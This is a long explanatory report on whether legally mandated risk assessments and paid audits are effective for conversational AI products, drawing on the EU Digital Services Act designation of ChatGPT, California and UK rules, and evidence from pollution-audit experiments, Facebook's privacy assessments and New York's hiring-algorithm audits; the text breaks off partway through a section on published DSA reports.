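# Are periodic mandated risk assessments effective for conversational AI products?

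## What a mandated risk assessment is and which chatbots need one

A mandated risk assessment is a document in which a company must, by law, describe what harm its chatbot may cause, how likely and how severe that harm is, and what the company does about it. Several laws now require chatbot makers to write one, and some also make the company pay an outsider to check its compliance. Lawmakers hope that a company that has to look for dangers will find some and have trouble ignoring them. But a company could instead file a long document and keep selling the same product.

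On 31 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, placed OpenAI's ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. It was the first AI chatbot to enter that tier, as Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The tier is for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which the Commission designates as "very large" online platforms or search engines. The Commission's list of these services gives ChatGPT 159.1 million users, a figure supplied by OpenAI, compared with 119 million for Microsoft's Bing and 364 million for Google Search.

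The Commission designates a service based on its size and does not need to find that the service has hurt anyone. Most chatbots are not designated. As of 6 November 2026, the Commission's list does not include Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, or companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI. The DSA covers Grok only because it is built into the social network X. A companion app with two million devoted teenage users would not have to do a yearly assessment under the DSA, however worrying its design, because the threshold is based on the number of users, not the danger to each of them.

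### Three checks on one feature

"Risk assessment", "audit" and "impact assessment" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. To see the difference, suppose a company wants its chatbot to remember past conversations, so that a user who mentioned a divorce in March does not have to explain it again in June.

In the risk assessment, the company's own staff examine how a feature such as memory may affect people and society. One danger is dependence. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, describes a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child that it missed them and promises always to be there. No single message looks harmful, but over months the child may come to rely on the chatbot at the expense of other people. The staff would have to estimate how many users this could affect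 and how badly, then choose a response, such as switching memory off for minors.

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) on the same feature starts from the data. UK and EU data protection law requires one before a company begins any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The company describes what it will store and why, considers whether it needs to store that much, and sets out the risks to the people concerned and its measures against them. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, notes that a chatbot user may reveal an occupation, health concerns, a location and political leanings in a single session. She thinks ChatGPT's memory across sessions should count as profiling, which in EU law means the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person. A DPIA would deal with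 leaks and unwanted inferences from such data, and might lead to a shorter storage period or an off switch. "Rights and freedoms" is broad enough to include emotional dependence, but an author who begins with the data may never consider it, so a DPIA that handles the data risks well could still hardly cover the lonely child.

After the company completes its assessment, an outside auditor checks whether the company wrote it on time, whether it covers the risks the law lists, and whether the off switch works as the company claims. Because auditors judge compliance with legal duties, a company can pass the audit with a product that still harms some of its users.

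### The yearly cycle under the DSA

The DSA arranges these duties in a cycle, which its Articles 34, 35, 37 and 42 set out in order.

Article 34 contains the risk assessment. A designated company must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks of its service, meaning risks to society that arise from the service's design, its functioning or the use people make of it. The article, which legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines* reproduces with its neighbours, names four groups of risk:

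- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression and the rights of the child
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security
- harm in connection with gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to a person's physical or mental well-being

For each risk, the company must consider how its algorithms, content moderation, terms of use, advertising and data practices increase or reduce the risk. It must also consider regional and language differences and deliberate manipulation of the service. It must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to regulators on request.

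Article 34 requires a company to complete its first assessment by the day its new duties begin and another at least once a year after that. These assessments are calendar-based, meaning they fall due whether or not the product has changed. The company must also complete a change-triggered assessment before it releases any functionality "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. Article 34 does not define a critical impact, so the company first judges for itself whether a new model or a memory feature qualifies. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) expects this duty to be a heavier burden for AI companies than for older platforms, because AI companies change their models and features so quickly, and notes that they have little guidance to work from.

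Article 35 requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. It lists possible measures, from redesigning the service and testing its algorithms to age verification and parental controls, but the company decides which to take. Many of the listed measures suit a social network better than a chatbot. For instance, faster removal of posts that users report has no obvious counterpart when the company's own model writes the text.

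Under Article 37, the company must undergo an independent audit at least once a year and pay for it. As Olaizola Rosenblat notes, the company also selects the auditor. To limit the resulting conflict of interest, an audit firm may not have sold the company other services on the same matters in the previous twelve months, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and may not charge a fee that depends on the result. The company must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises. The auditors then issue an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and either of the last two comes with recommendations. Within a month, the company must either set out how it will carry out the recommendations or explain why it won't and describe any alternative measures it has taken.

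Article 42 of the adopted text from the Council of the EU requires the company to send its completed risk assessment report to the Commission and the national regulator without undue delay. The company must publish the assessment results, the mitigation measures and the audit together within three months of receiving the audit report. It may remove confidential information from the public version, along with anything that could weaken the service's security or harm its users, as long as it gives regulators the full text and explains the cuts.

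### When ChatGPT's first assessment is due

The strictest duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation. The Commission's press release *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives the date for ChatGPT as "by January 2027". The advertising trade site PPC Land (2026) put the deadline at the end of December 2026, counting four months from the day of the announcement. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* also mentions four months but puts the deadline at the end of November, which is a miscount.

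No DSA assessment of ChatGPT is public yet, and OpenAI is not late with one. If the first audit takes the full year that Article 37 allows, and OpenAI then uses the three months it has to publish, the assessment will become public in the spring of 2028, though OpenAI could publish it sooner. Until it does, almost everything that outsiders know about DSA assessments comes from social networks, online shops and conventional search engines, and applies to chatbots only by analogy.

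### Why a chatbot counts as a search engine

The DSA has no category for chatbots. Its strictest tier covers only online platforms and search engines, so the Commission had to choose between them for ChatGPT. An online platform stores content from its users and spreads it to the public, as Reddit does with posts and Roblox does with games, while ChatGPT mostly writes an answer for one person. A search engine, in the definition that Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* quotes, lets users search "in principle, all websites" and "returns results in any format", which can include a paragraph of prose with links. The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT responds to queries "including by searching the web", and so is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. OpenAI did not contest this. A Commission source told the news agency Agence Europe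 that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot inside a social network, like Grok.

The classification settled ChatGPT's tier but left some doubt about how much of the product the assessment has to cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the 159.1 million are users of the search function, who are only some of ChatGPT's European users. Most people know ChatGPT as a chat window, and a chat may not involve a web search. For example, a teenager could tell ChatGPT about her loneliness every night without triggering one. If the designation covered only search, OpenAI could write a lawful assessment that addressed news sources and elections but not users like her.

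Designating part of a product has some precedent. The Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because of Channels, its tool for broadcasting to large audiences, and treated private messages separately, as Lacourt (2026) explains in *European Commission designates Whatsapp as a VLOP under the DSA*. A cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether ChatGPT's search and conversation are one service or two, and whether treating them as two would leave gaps in the rules, according to the regulatory news service MLex.

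The case for covering conversation nevertheless looks stronger. Article 34 extends to a service's "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may well be one. The Commission used similar words in August when it described its new investigative powers. The WhatsApp comparison is also weaker than it seems, because channels and private messages are separate features and WhatsApp users know which one they have open. ChatGPT users no longer have to choose a search mode, because the product searches whenever a query seems to need it. A single conversation can move in and out of "search" several times without the user noticing, and it would be odd for a duty to protect her mental well-being to start and stop each time.

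Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that even if the "related systems" argument fails, Article 34 would still let regulators examine how the model behind ChatGPT works, because its training and choice of sources shape the information that search users receive. That route seems better suited to misinformation than to dependence. These legal questions remain unsettled, and by 6 November the Commission had not published the text of its designation decision. OpenAI's first assessment will show which reading the company has adopted.

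### The UK's Children's code and California's SB 243

Two laws outside the EU reach chatbots that fall far below 45 million users, and each demands a narrower document than the DSA does.

The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, usually known as the Children's code, sets fifteen standards for online services that under-18s are likely to use. The service need not be aimed at children, so the code can cover a general chatbot that is popular with schoolchildren. One standard requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) that considers the risks to children and allows for their different ages and needs. The company should complete the DPIA before launch, but it has no fixed yearly date for repeating it and no general duty to publish it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, can demand to see the DPIA and has audited companies against the code.

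California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots. It defines these as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across conversations, so a general assistant may qualify even if it isn't marketed as a friend or partner. The operator must keep a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. From July 2027, it must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that gives the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describes its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The Office will publish data from these reports.

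SB 243 requires much less than a full risk assessment. It concentrates on one kind of harm and doesn't require an outside audit. The number of referrals, which companies must report, will be hard to interpret on its own. If a company's referrals double, its detection may have improved, more of its users may be in crisis, or it may have more users. A separate California measure, SB 1119, calls for a broader assessment and a new one when the product changes materially.

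The EU may soon base its requirement on more than size, too. On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would require a risk assessment before deployment for companion and general chatbots that minors can use. According to Roeingh, even small firms would have to do this first assessment, but they would be exempt from ongoing monitoring afterwards.

### Four tests of effectiveness

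An assessment can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so it helps to ask separately whether it found the risk, changed the product, and reduced harm, and whether outsiders can check the company's claims.

Companies do fail at the first of these. In May 2026, about two years after designating the online marketplace Temu, the Commission fined it €200 million for failing to assess the systemic risks of illegal products on its site, PPC Land reports. A regulator can often establish a failure like this from the risk assessment and some independent knowledge of the product.

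The company's staff write that the imagined memory feature may deepen dependence among minors, and they rate the risk as high. Under "mitigation" they list the existing terms of use and a new page in the help centre. This assessment may be honest and perceptive, and it passes the first test, but it fails the second because the chatbot that children use hasn't changed.

Now suppose the company does act, and switches memory off for everyone under 18. This changes the product but may not make children safer. Roeingh points out that a child may have disclosed suicidal thoughts the previous evening, and a chatbot with no record of that conversation could miss vital context the next day. The KIDS Act proposal would bar chatbots from reusing a minor's earlier conversations, but it makes an exception for safety because of cases like this. Without such an exception, a well-meant change could pass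 the second test and fail the third. To find out, someone would have to measure harm before and after the change, preferably with a comparison group of similar users whose chatbot stayed the same. This takes much more work than reading a report, so the third test is the hardest to apply.

The last test is whether other people can verify the company's claims. Suppose the company announces that distressing conversations have fallen 30% since it changed the feature. It counted those conversations with its own software and removed the method from the public report as confidential. The figure may be accurate, but a parent, a researcher or a rival company can't check it, and the auditor can vouch for it only if the audit included the raw data.

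## What theory and field experiments say about self-assessment and paid auditors

The DSA and the Children's code both rely on the company that built the product to find its dangers. Regulators took this approach with meat plants, chemical works and users of toxic solvents long before chatbots existed, so there is theory about when it should work and some evidence on whether it does.

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's activity at which the government intervenes. A technology-based rule tells the firm what to do, such as fitting a particular filter to a chimney. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a limit on the soot leaving the chimney, and lets the firm decide how to achieve it. Management-based regulation applies earlier, while the firm is still planning. It requires the firm to study its own hazards and write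 a plan for dealing with them, but leaves much of the plan's content to the firm. A mandated risk assessment for a chatbot is management-based, as was nearly all the AI regulation that Western governments had produced when Hadfield and Clark (2023) surveyed it in *Regulatory Markets*.

### The case for letting a company assess itself

The main argument for self-assessment is that the company knows its product best. OpenAI's staff can find out which conversations run longest, who has them and what changed after the last update, while a regulator would have to ask the company. Coglianese and Lazer add that managers are more likely to follow rules their own organisation wrote, and that a firm free to choose its own approach may find a cheaper or better solution than the regulator would prescribe.

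They also argue that having to plan makes a firm look for improvements when it otherwise wouldn't. Suppose a study of the firm's operations has a 10% chance of finding a change that saves $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so a sensible manager won't commission it if it costs $150,000, and any improvement stays undiscovered. If the law requires the study, there is a 10% chance that the firm will find the change, which it will then make voluntarily.

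Massachusetts applied this idea in its 1989 Toxics Use Reduction Act, which requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to trace those chemicals through their facilities and write a plan for using less. A state-authorised planner must certify the plan, but the firm doesn't have to carry it out. Coglianese and Nash (2006) recount in *Management-Based Strategies* that industry negotiated the law with an environmental group to avoid bans on chemicals, which may explain why it demands so little. Even so, in one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects in their plans. That figure is self-reported and includes facilities that carried out only some of their projects, but it would probably have been lower if the law were purely ceremonial.

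Coglianese and Lazer think management-based regulation makes most sense when the government can't easily measure the result it cares about and firms differ too much, or change too fast, for one technical rule to suit them all. Chatbots meet both conditions. Regulators have no easy way to measure emotional dependence, and a companion app with a flirtatious persona needs different safeguards from a general assistant that helps with homework. A detailed technical rule for either could be out of date within months.

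Chatbots look like a good candidate for this approach in theory. But if the regulator can't measure dependence, it will also struggle to tell whether a company's plan for reducing it is any good. Coglianese and Lazer call the benefits "just potential" until the regulator can get firms to take public goals seriously in their plans and then act on them.

American food safety rules show one way to ease the problem. Meat and poultry plants must map each stage of production, identify where contamination could enter, set limits at those points and monitor them. The old method, in which inspectors looked at and smelled carcasses, was little use against bacteria. The US Department of Agriculture also has meat tested for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, which gives some measure of the results. But in 2002 the US General Accounting Office reported that inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate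 the plants' plans. A regulator reading a chatbot company's assessment will need people who understand both language models and adolescent psychology, and few people do.

### When a company fixes a risk, and when it avoids writing it down

Once a company has found a risk, it has to decide whether to do anything about it. If it thinks only about money, it will fix the risk when

C < p × L

C is the cost of the fix minus anything the company gains from it, such as more trust from parents. The variable p is the probability that a regulator or court catches the company leaving the risk in place, and L is what the company then loses in fines, damages and lost business. The expected cost of being caught is therefore p × L.

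Suppose that the imagined memory feature may make lonely children dependent on a chatbot, and that switching it off for minors would cost the company $20 million in lost subscriptions. If the company keeps the feature on when it should have switched it off, there is a 5% chance that a regulator will catch it and it will lose $200 million. The expected penalty is 5% of $200 million, or $10 million, so the company keeps the feature on. It would switch the feature off if the chance of being caught were above 10%, because the expected penalty would then exceed $20 million.

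These figures are invented, and real companies are less calculating. They don't know p, and some of their staff will want to protect children whatever the expense. But the inequality shows why an assessment duty may achieve nothing by itself. Coglianese and Lazer, using a more elaborate model, also conclude that where a firm's interests and the public's diverge, the regulator has to raise the chance of detection, the penalty or both.

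Suppose an employee writes in the risk assessment that the memory feature "may deepen dependence among isolated minors" and rates the risk as high. If children come to harm, a regulator or a parent's lawyer could use that sentence to prove that the company knew. If the document raises the chance of being caught from 5% to 15%, the company's cheapest option is to fix the feature for $20 million. Without the sentence, the company could have kept the feature at an expected cost of $10 million, so having it in writing leaves the company $10 million worse off.

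A duty to assess risks works as lawmakers intend when the company describes them frankly in writing, but doing so loses the company money. It can avoid this without lying by commissioning a narrower study, describing the risk as theoretical, or having lawyers edit the draft until little substance remains. It may even prefer not to investigate. Coglianese and Lazer extend their example of a study with a 10% chance of saving the firm $1 million. They add a 10% chance that the study also uncovers something that helps only the public, and that the regulator then forces the firm to spend $2 million on it. The study's expected value falls from a gain of $100,000 to a loss of $100,000, before the firm has paid for the study itself.

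Where the law requires an assessment, however, a company can also be fined for what it leaves out, as Temu was. If the fine for omitting an obvious risk is large enough, disclosing the risk can be cheaper. But the regulator must know enough about the product to notice the omission. Coglianese and Lazer suggest giving the regulator access to the data behind the plan, punishing firms that falsify it, protecting whistleblowers and measuring some of the data independently. These measures all make it harder for a company to profit from a vague assessment.

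### Paperwork without change

A company can also write a thorough assessment, appoint a risk committee and train all its staff, yet leave the product as it was. This is symbolic compliance, in which an organisation adopts the visible forms a law calls for without changing the conduct the law was meant to change. It need not be cynical, since people whose job is to produce an assessment may sincerely regard finishing it as success.

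The closest thing to a test of this comes from research on environmental management systems, a company's internal rules for setting environmental goals, assigning responsibility and checking progress. One study in Coglianese and Nash's review found that British facilities with such systems kept better records and trained their workers better than similar facilities without them. But they had just as many accidents, and regulators took enforcement action against them just as often. An auditor who looked at the records and training would have rated these facilities higher than the others, even though they were no safer.

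Other studies found better results. American facilities with environmental management systems certified to the international standard ISO 14001 tended to cut their harmful air emissions more than other facilities did, and electronics plants with such systems released somewhat smaller amounts of toxic pollution. Coglianese and Nash judge the evidence, on balance, to be increasingly favourable. But most of these firms chose to adopt a system, and firms that choose to may already be more committed to cutting pollution. The wood products company Louisiana Pacific introduced its system after the US Environmental Protection Agency had sued it over unlawful air releases, and the lawsuit may have had more effect than the system. The same problem applies to voluntary safety reports from AI companies, because careful companies may be the ones that publish them.

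### Bennear's study of mandatory pollution plans

Studying firms that had no choice would be more informative. In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted laws requiring management-based planning for toxic chemicals, while other states did not. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time and compared changes at plants that had to plan with those at plants that didn't. Comparing changes rather than levels keeps a state's cleaner starting point from looking like an effect of its law.

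Plants under the planning laws cut their total toxic releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by using less of a chemical. The effect is usually put at an extra fall in releases of about 30%, which faded after roughly six years. A plausible explanation is that planning turned up cheap improvements and the plants eventually ran out of them. A law that requires only planning would then achieve little more, because the remaining improvements cost the plant more than they save. If chatbot assessments follow the same pattern, the first one or two may be the most useful, and a regulator who judged the system by those would expect too much from later ones.

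The study has two weaknesses. The states chose whether to pass these laws, so something else about them, such as angrier residents, may have pushed plants to clean up. And the data on releases come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register that plants fill in themselves. A related study of pollution prevention programmes, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Some of the fall in Bennear's data could therefore come from plants reporting less of what they released. She recognised this kind of problem and also examined whether the regulated plants reported fewer chemicals.

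Bennear's result is still the best reason to think that mandatory self-assessment can do some good without much enforcement. How far it applies to chatbots depends on whether reducing harm also saves the company money. A plant that uses less solvent spends less on it, so its plan can pay for itself, and C in the inequality above may be negative. A companion app whose users form weaker attachments may lose subscribers. Private and public interests still overlap somewhat, since very long conversations use computing power that the company pays for and a scandal can drive users away, but the overlap looks smaller than in a factory. Researchers can also add up pounds of solvent across 31,000 plants, but they have no comparable unit for a chatbot's effect on its users' friendships.

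### Auditors in Gujarat

The DSA adds an outside auditor to the company's own assessment, and the strongest evidence on auditors whom companies choose and pay comes from factories in western India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits in three seasons of the year, measures what comes out of the plant's chimneys and drains, and sends a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

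The safeguards were strict on paper. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years and could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, compared with ten under the DSA. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper audit would have cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

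Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample contained 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They picked about half at random for the new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010, and left the others with the old one. The new system had four parts:

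- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900, from a central pool, whatever the report said.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges went back, unannounced, to check 20% of the readings. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
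- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The parts support one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. Without back-checks, auditors could take a higher fee and go on inventing readings. And if the fee were too low to cover the laboratory work, even an honest auditor couldn't report accurately.

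Late in the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, to compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, where a plant passes without its emissions seeming suspiciously low.

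| Airborne particles: share of readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Some plants were much cleaner than their reports suggested. Duflo and colleagues explain that writing down a number that just passes costs less than measuring and documenting a very low one. Across all the pollutants they studied, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

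The new system cut such false reports by about 80% but didn't end them, as the remaining gap between 39% and 14% shows. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where they had random assignments and fixed fees. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused the difference.

Honest auditing then led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary.) Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the overall difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme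 readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because only the worst polluters cleaned up. The regulator's record of penalties explains why. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%. In the inequality, truthful audits raised p for every plant, but L was large only for the dirtiest. Better auditing of chatbots would presumably have the same limitation. If regulators never penalise companies over emotional dependence, an accurate report of it gives them little financial reason to act.

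Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so the separate effect of each is unknown. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but that comparison was not randomised. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits.

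The same conflict of interest exists under the DSA, though it may be weaker. The Gujarat auditors were small firms competing on price, while a large accounting firm has a worldwide reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in a market with a few big auditors, but say recent American financial history shows that it isn't enough. Random assignment would also need to be adjusted, because an auditor can get to know a textile plant's drains in a day but may need months to understand how a chatbot company trains, tests and updates its models. For complicated clients, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments that last more than a year.

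Back-checks are the hardest part to transfer to chatbots. Two engineers who sample the same drain ten days apart should get similar numbers, and the law sets the limits. Some chatbot behaviour can be checked in a similar way. An auditor could send a fixed set of messages written as if by suicidal users, repeat each one fifty times because the replies vary, and count how often the chatbot mentions a crisis line. Another auditor could repeat the test if the company hadn't replaced the model in the meantime.

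Emotional harm is harder to audit because auditors would first have to agree on what dependence is, then separate people whom the chatbot made lonelier from people who were already lonely. Two honest auditors could look at the same conversations and disagree, so a regulator comparing their reports couldn't tell a lenient auditor from one who defines dependence differently. An auditor of a companion app could please a client by choosing a definition of dependence that favors the client, whereas an auditor in Gujarat had to write down a false number.

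### Facebook's two-yearly privacy assessments

Facebook is a well-known case of a technology company failing despite outside assessment. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, finalised a settlement with Facebook over charges that the company had deceived users about their privacy. The order required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme and to have an independent professional assess it every two years for twenty years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) as the assessor.

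The researcher Aleksandr Kogan set up a personality quiz on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed it, and through them Kogan also collected data on their Facebook friends, up to 87 million people by Facebook's later estimate. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of this from a newspaper report in December 2015. In its assessment for February 2015 to February 2017, a period that includes that discovery, PwC still concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. The affair became a public scandal in March 2018.

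The form of the assessment helps to explain this. PwC examined a statement by Facebook's management that the company had a privacy programme and that its controls worked. In this kind of assessment, the assessor checks whether the company follows the procedures it has described. Until 2015 Facebook's own rules allowed apps to collect data about a user's friends, so a control could work as described while Kogan's quiz gathered millions of profiles. When the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, it also changed the terms so that assessors must gather facts, take samples and run tests of their own, and may not rely mainly on what management tells them.

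One failure can't show how often such assessments fail, and nobody knows how many smaller problems the privacy programme prevented. But a chatbot company has more in common with this case than with a textile factory. A large company with fast-changing software hired a reputable assessor, who checked procedures on a fixed schedule and missed a harm that those procedures allowed. A chatbot auditor could likewise confirm that the company reviews every new feature for risks to minors and still not learn whether those reviews ever stopped one.

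The DSA is stronger on paper, since its auditors have a right to the company's data and companies must publish the audits, whereas the public saw only heavily redacted copies of Facebook's assessments. But chatbot auditors have a harder task. When data goes to the wrong recipient, there can be a record of who received what, which lets investigators reconstruct the event years later, but a chatbot company has no such record of a teenager who slowly stops seeing friends.

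### New York City's yearly bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* addresses bias in software that scores or screens candidates for jobs and promotions, a harm that is much easier to calculate. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as one of the first anywhere to mandate an independent audit of algorithms for bias. Employers may use such software only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

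The auditor mainly calculates an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects people from one group divided by the highest rate for any group. If the tool advances 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 30/50, or 0.6. Auditors with the same data should get the same answer. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

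Enforcement of New York City's AI audit law began on 5 July 2023. That September, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found only five companies that had published audit results, even after asking lawyers and auditors for tips. In a larger search in 2024, Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

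These counts don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer that thinks its recruiters make the real decisions can choose to publish nothing, and an outsider looking at its website can't tell whether the employer is exempt, mistaken or hiding something. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

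The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could have asked the employers, but it mostly waited for complaints, and received two in two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller audited this enforcement and called it "ineffective" in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff had made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had surveyed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

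Waiting for complaints is likely to work just as badly for chatbots. A rejected applicant often doesn't know that software played a part, and a teenager who depends on a chatbot may see it as a friend and not want to report it.

The problem of scope affects some of these laws more than others. The Commission decides which services fall into the DSA's strictest tier, so OpenAI can't decide for itself that ChatGPT is exempt. California's SB 243 and the UK's Children's code are closer to New York's position because they apply to many smaller companies, each of which first has to recognise that its product is a companion chatbot or that children are likely to use it. The regulator won't know which companies have done no assessment unless it keeps its own list of such products and asks their makers for the documents.

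## What the risk assessments published under the EU's Digital Services Act contain

By early 2026, the companies behind 25 services had sent risk assessments to the Commission and published versions of them. The services range from Facebook and Google Search to Wikipedia and the fashion shop Zalando. None is a stand-alone chatbot, but OpenAI will have to answer the same legal questions about ChatGPT, and these documents are the obvious models for its first assessment.

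Four studies examine the reports of social networks and search engines:

- The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) covers the assessments and audits that 19 services published in late 2024.
- The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) concentrates on Google Search, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X.
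- The Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy (2026), in *From First to Second Iteration*, compare the reports published in November 2025 with earlier ones. They look only at elections and civic discourse, meaning public debate about politics and society.
- ECNL's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, follows five platforms from 2023 to 2025 and is mainly about fundamental rights.

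Companies wrote their first assessments in 2023 but published none of them until late 2024, and by then some were already publishing their second. ECNL therefore counts three rounds up to 2025, while *From First to Second Iteration* counts two. Another round was due in late November 2026, after all four studies had appeared.

These studies are content analyses, in which researchers record whether a document answers a set of questions. *From First to Second Iteration* includes its questions, such as whether a company gives a baseline figure for a risk and explains why it preferred one measure to another. If a company wrote that teenagers can set a daily time limit but didn't say how many do, the researchers would record that it named a measure but gave no figure for its use.

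This method shows only what a company published. The company may have measured the time limit's effect and told only the Commission. The method also can't show whether teenagers are better off, because a careless company may still have published a well-written assessment.

Most of the groups behind these studies campaign for stricter rules. They cite one another's work, and several sent evidence to the regulators whose report appears below. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies would be. But anyone can check many of their findings, which concern whether a particular number or feature appears in a public document.

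### Harms that companies named themselves

The Knight-Georgetown Institute calls the first round an important step forward, because major platforms had never before reported on how their services might contribute to systemic risks in the EU. Google considered the risk that YouTube "stimulates behavioural addictions in children" and reported that, in response, it sends reminders to take a break or go to bed and has switched off autoplay in the YouTube Kids app and on supervised accounts. The Coordination Group judged that no other report it analysed dealt adequately with this risk.

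The Coordination Group found other practices worth copying. TikTok used the same table format for every risk and its countermeasures, so readers can move between them easily. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, published its scale for rating risks, which accounts for how many people are exposed. X cited outside research for some of its decisions.

Some later reports discuss the risks of platform design more openly. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), through which national regulators coordinate on the DSA, quotes several of them in its second yearly report. TikTok's 2025 assessment lists possible harms to younger users' well-being, including "extended use of the Platform", comparing oneself with others, and repeatedly viewing material that would be fine occasionally. The Coordination Group had found that TikTok's first report discussed mental health only in connection with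 suicide challenges and hoaxes. TikTok now acknowledges a risk it had left out, but adds that the effects may depend on the "choices of the individual".

Zalando, a clothing retailer, described a feedback loop in which customers' interactions with its service improve its personalisation, which can repeatedly expose them to the same beauty standards. Many companies can evidently identify and document risks in their own products, but the studies are much more critical of the steps that follow.

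### Screen-time tools without results

Google's report links YouTube's break reminders to a specific risk, which is more than most reports do. But the Coordination Group points out that neither the report nor YouTube's audit explains how the reminders were evaluated, so it is unclear whether children follow them or dismiss them.

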